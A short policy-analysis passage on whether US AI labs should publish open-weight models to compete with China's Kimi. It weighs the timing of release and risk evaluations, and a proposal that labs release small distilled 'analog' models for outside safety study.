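The plan's effect on competition with China would depend on how soon the labs published their best models. If they waited six months, the United States would have no better open model than Ergo, which was already about six months behind the closed frontier in early December. To match Moonshot, they would have to publish within about three months, while customers were still paying well for the same models. The risk evaluations could take up some of that time, and the strongest models might not pass.

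Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest a smaller obligation, which is that large labs publish small "analog" models distilled from their biggest closed ones, so that outsiders can study how the closed models work and test their safety. They aren't aiming to compete with China, but the rule could win America more users than a rival to Kimi would, because most downloads are of small models. It would also be fairly cheap, because the labs already have the large models and small ones need much less computing. Meta did something similar voluntarily with Muse Glimmer. A start-up that needs the most capable open model would still choose Kimi. However, a small model would give hackers less help than the published weights of Claude Fable.
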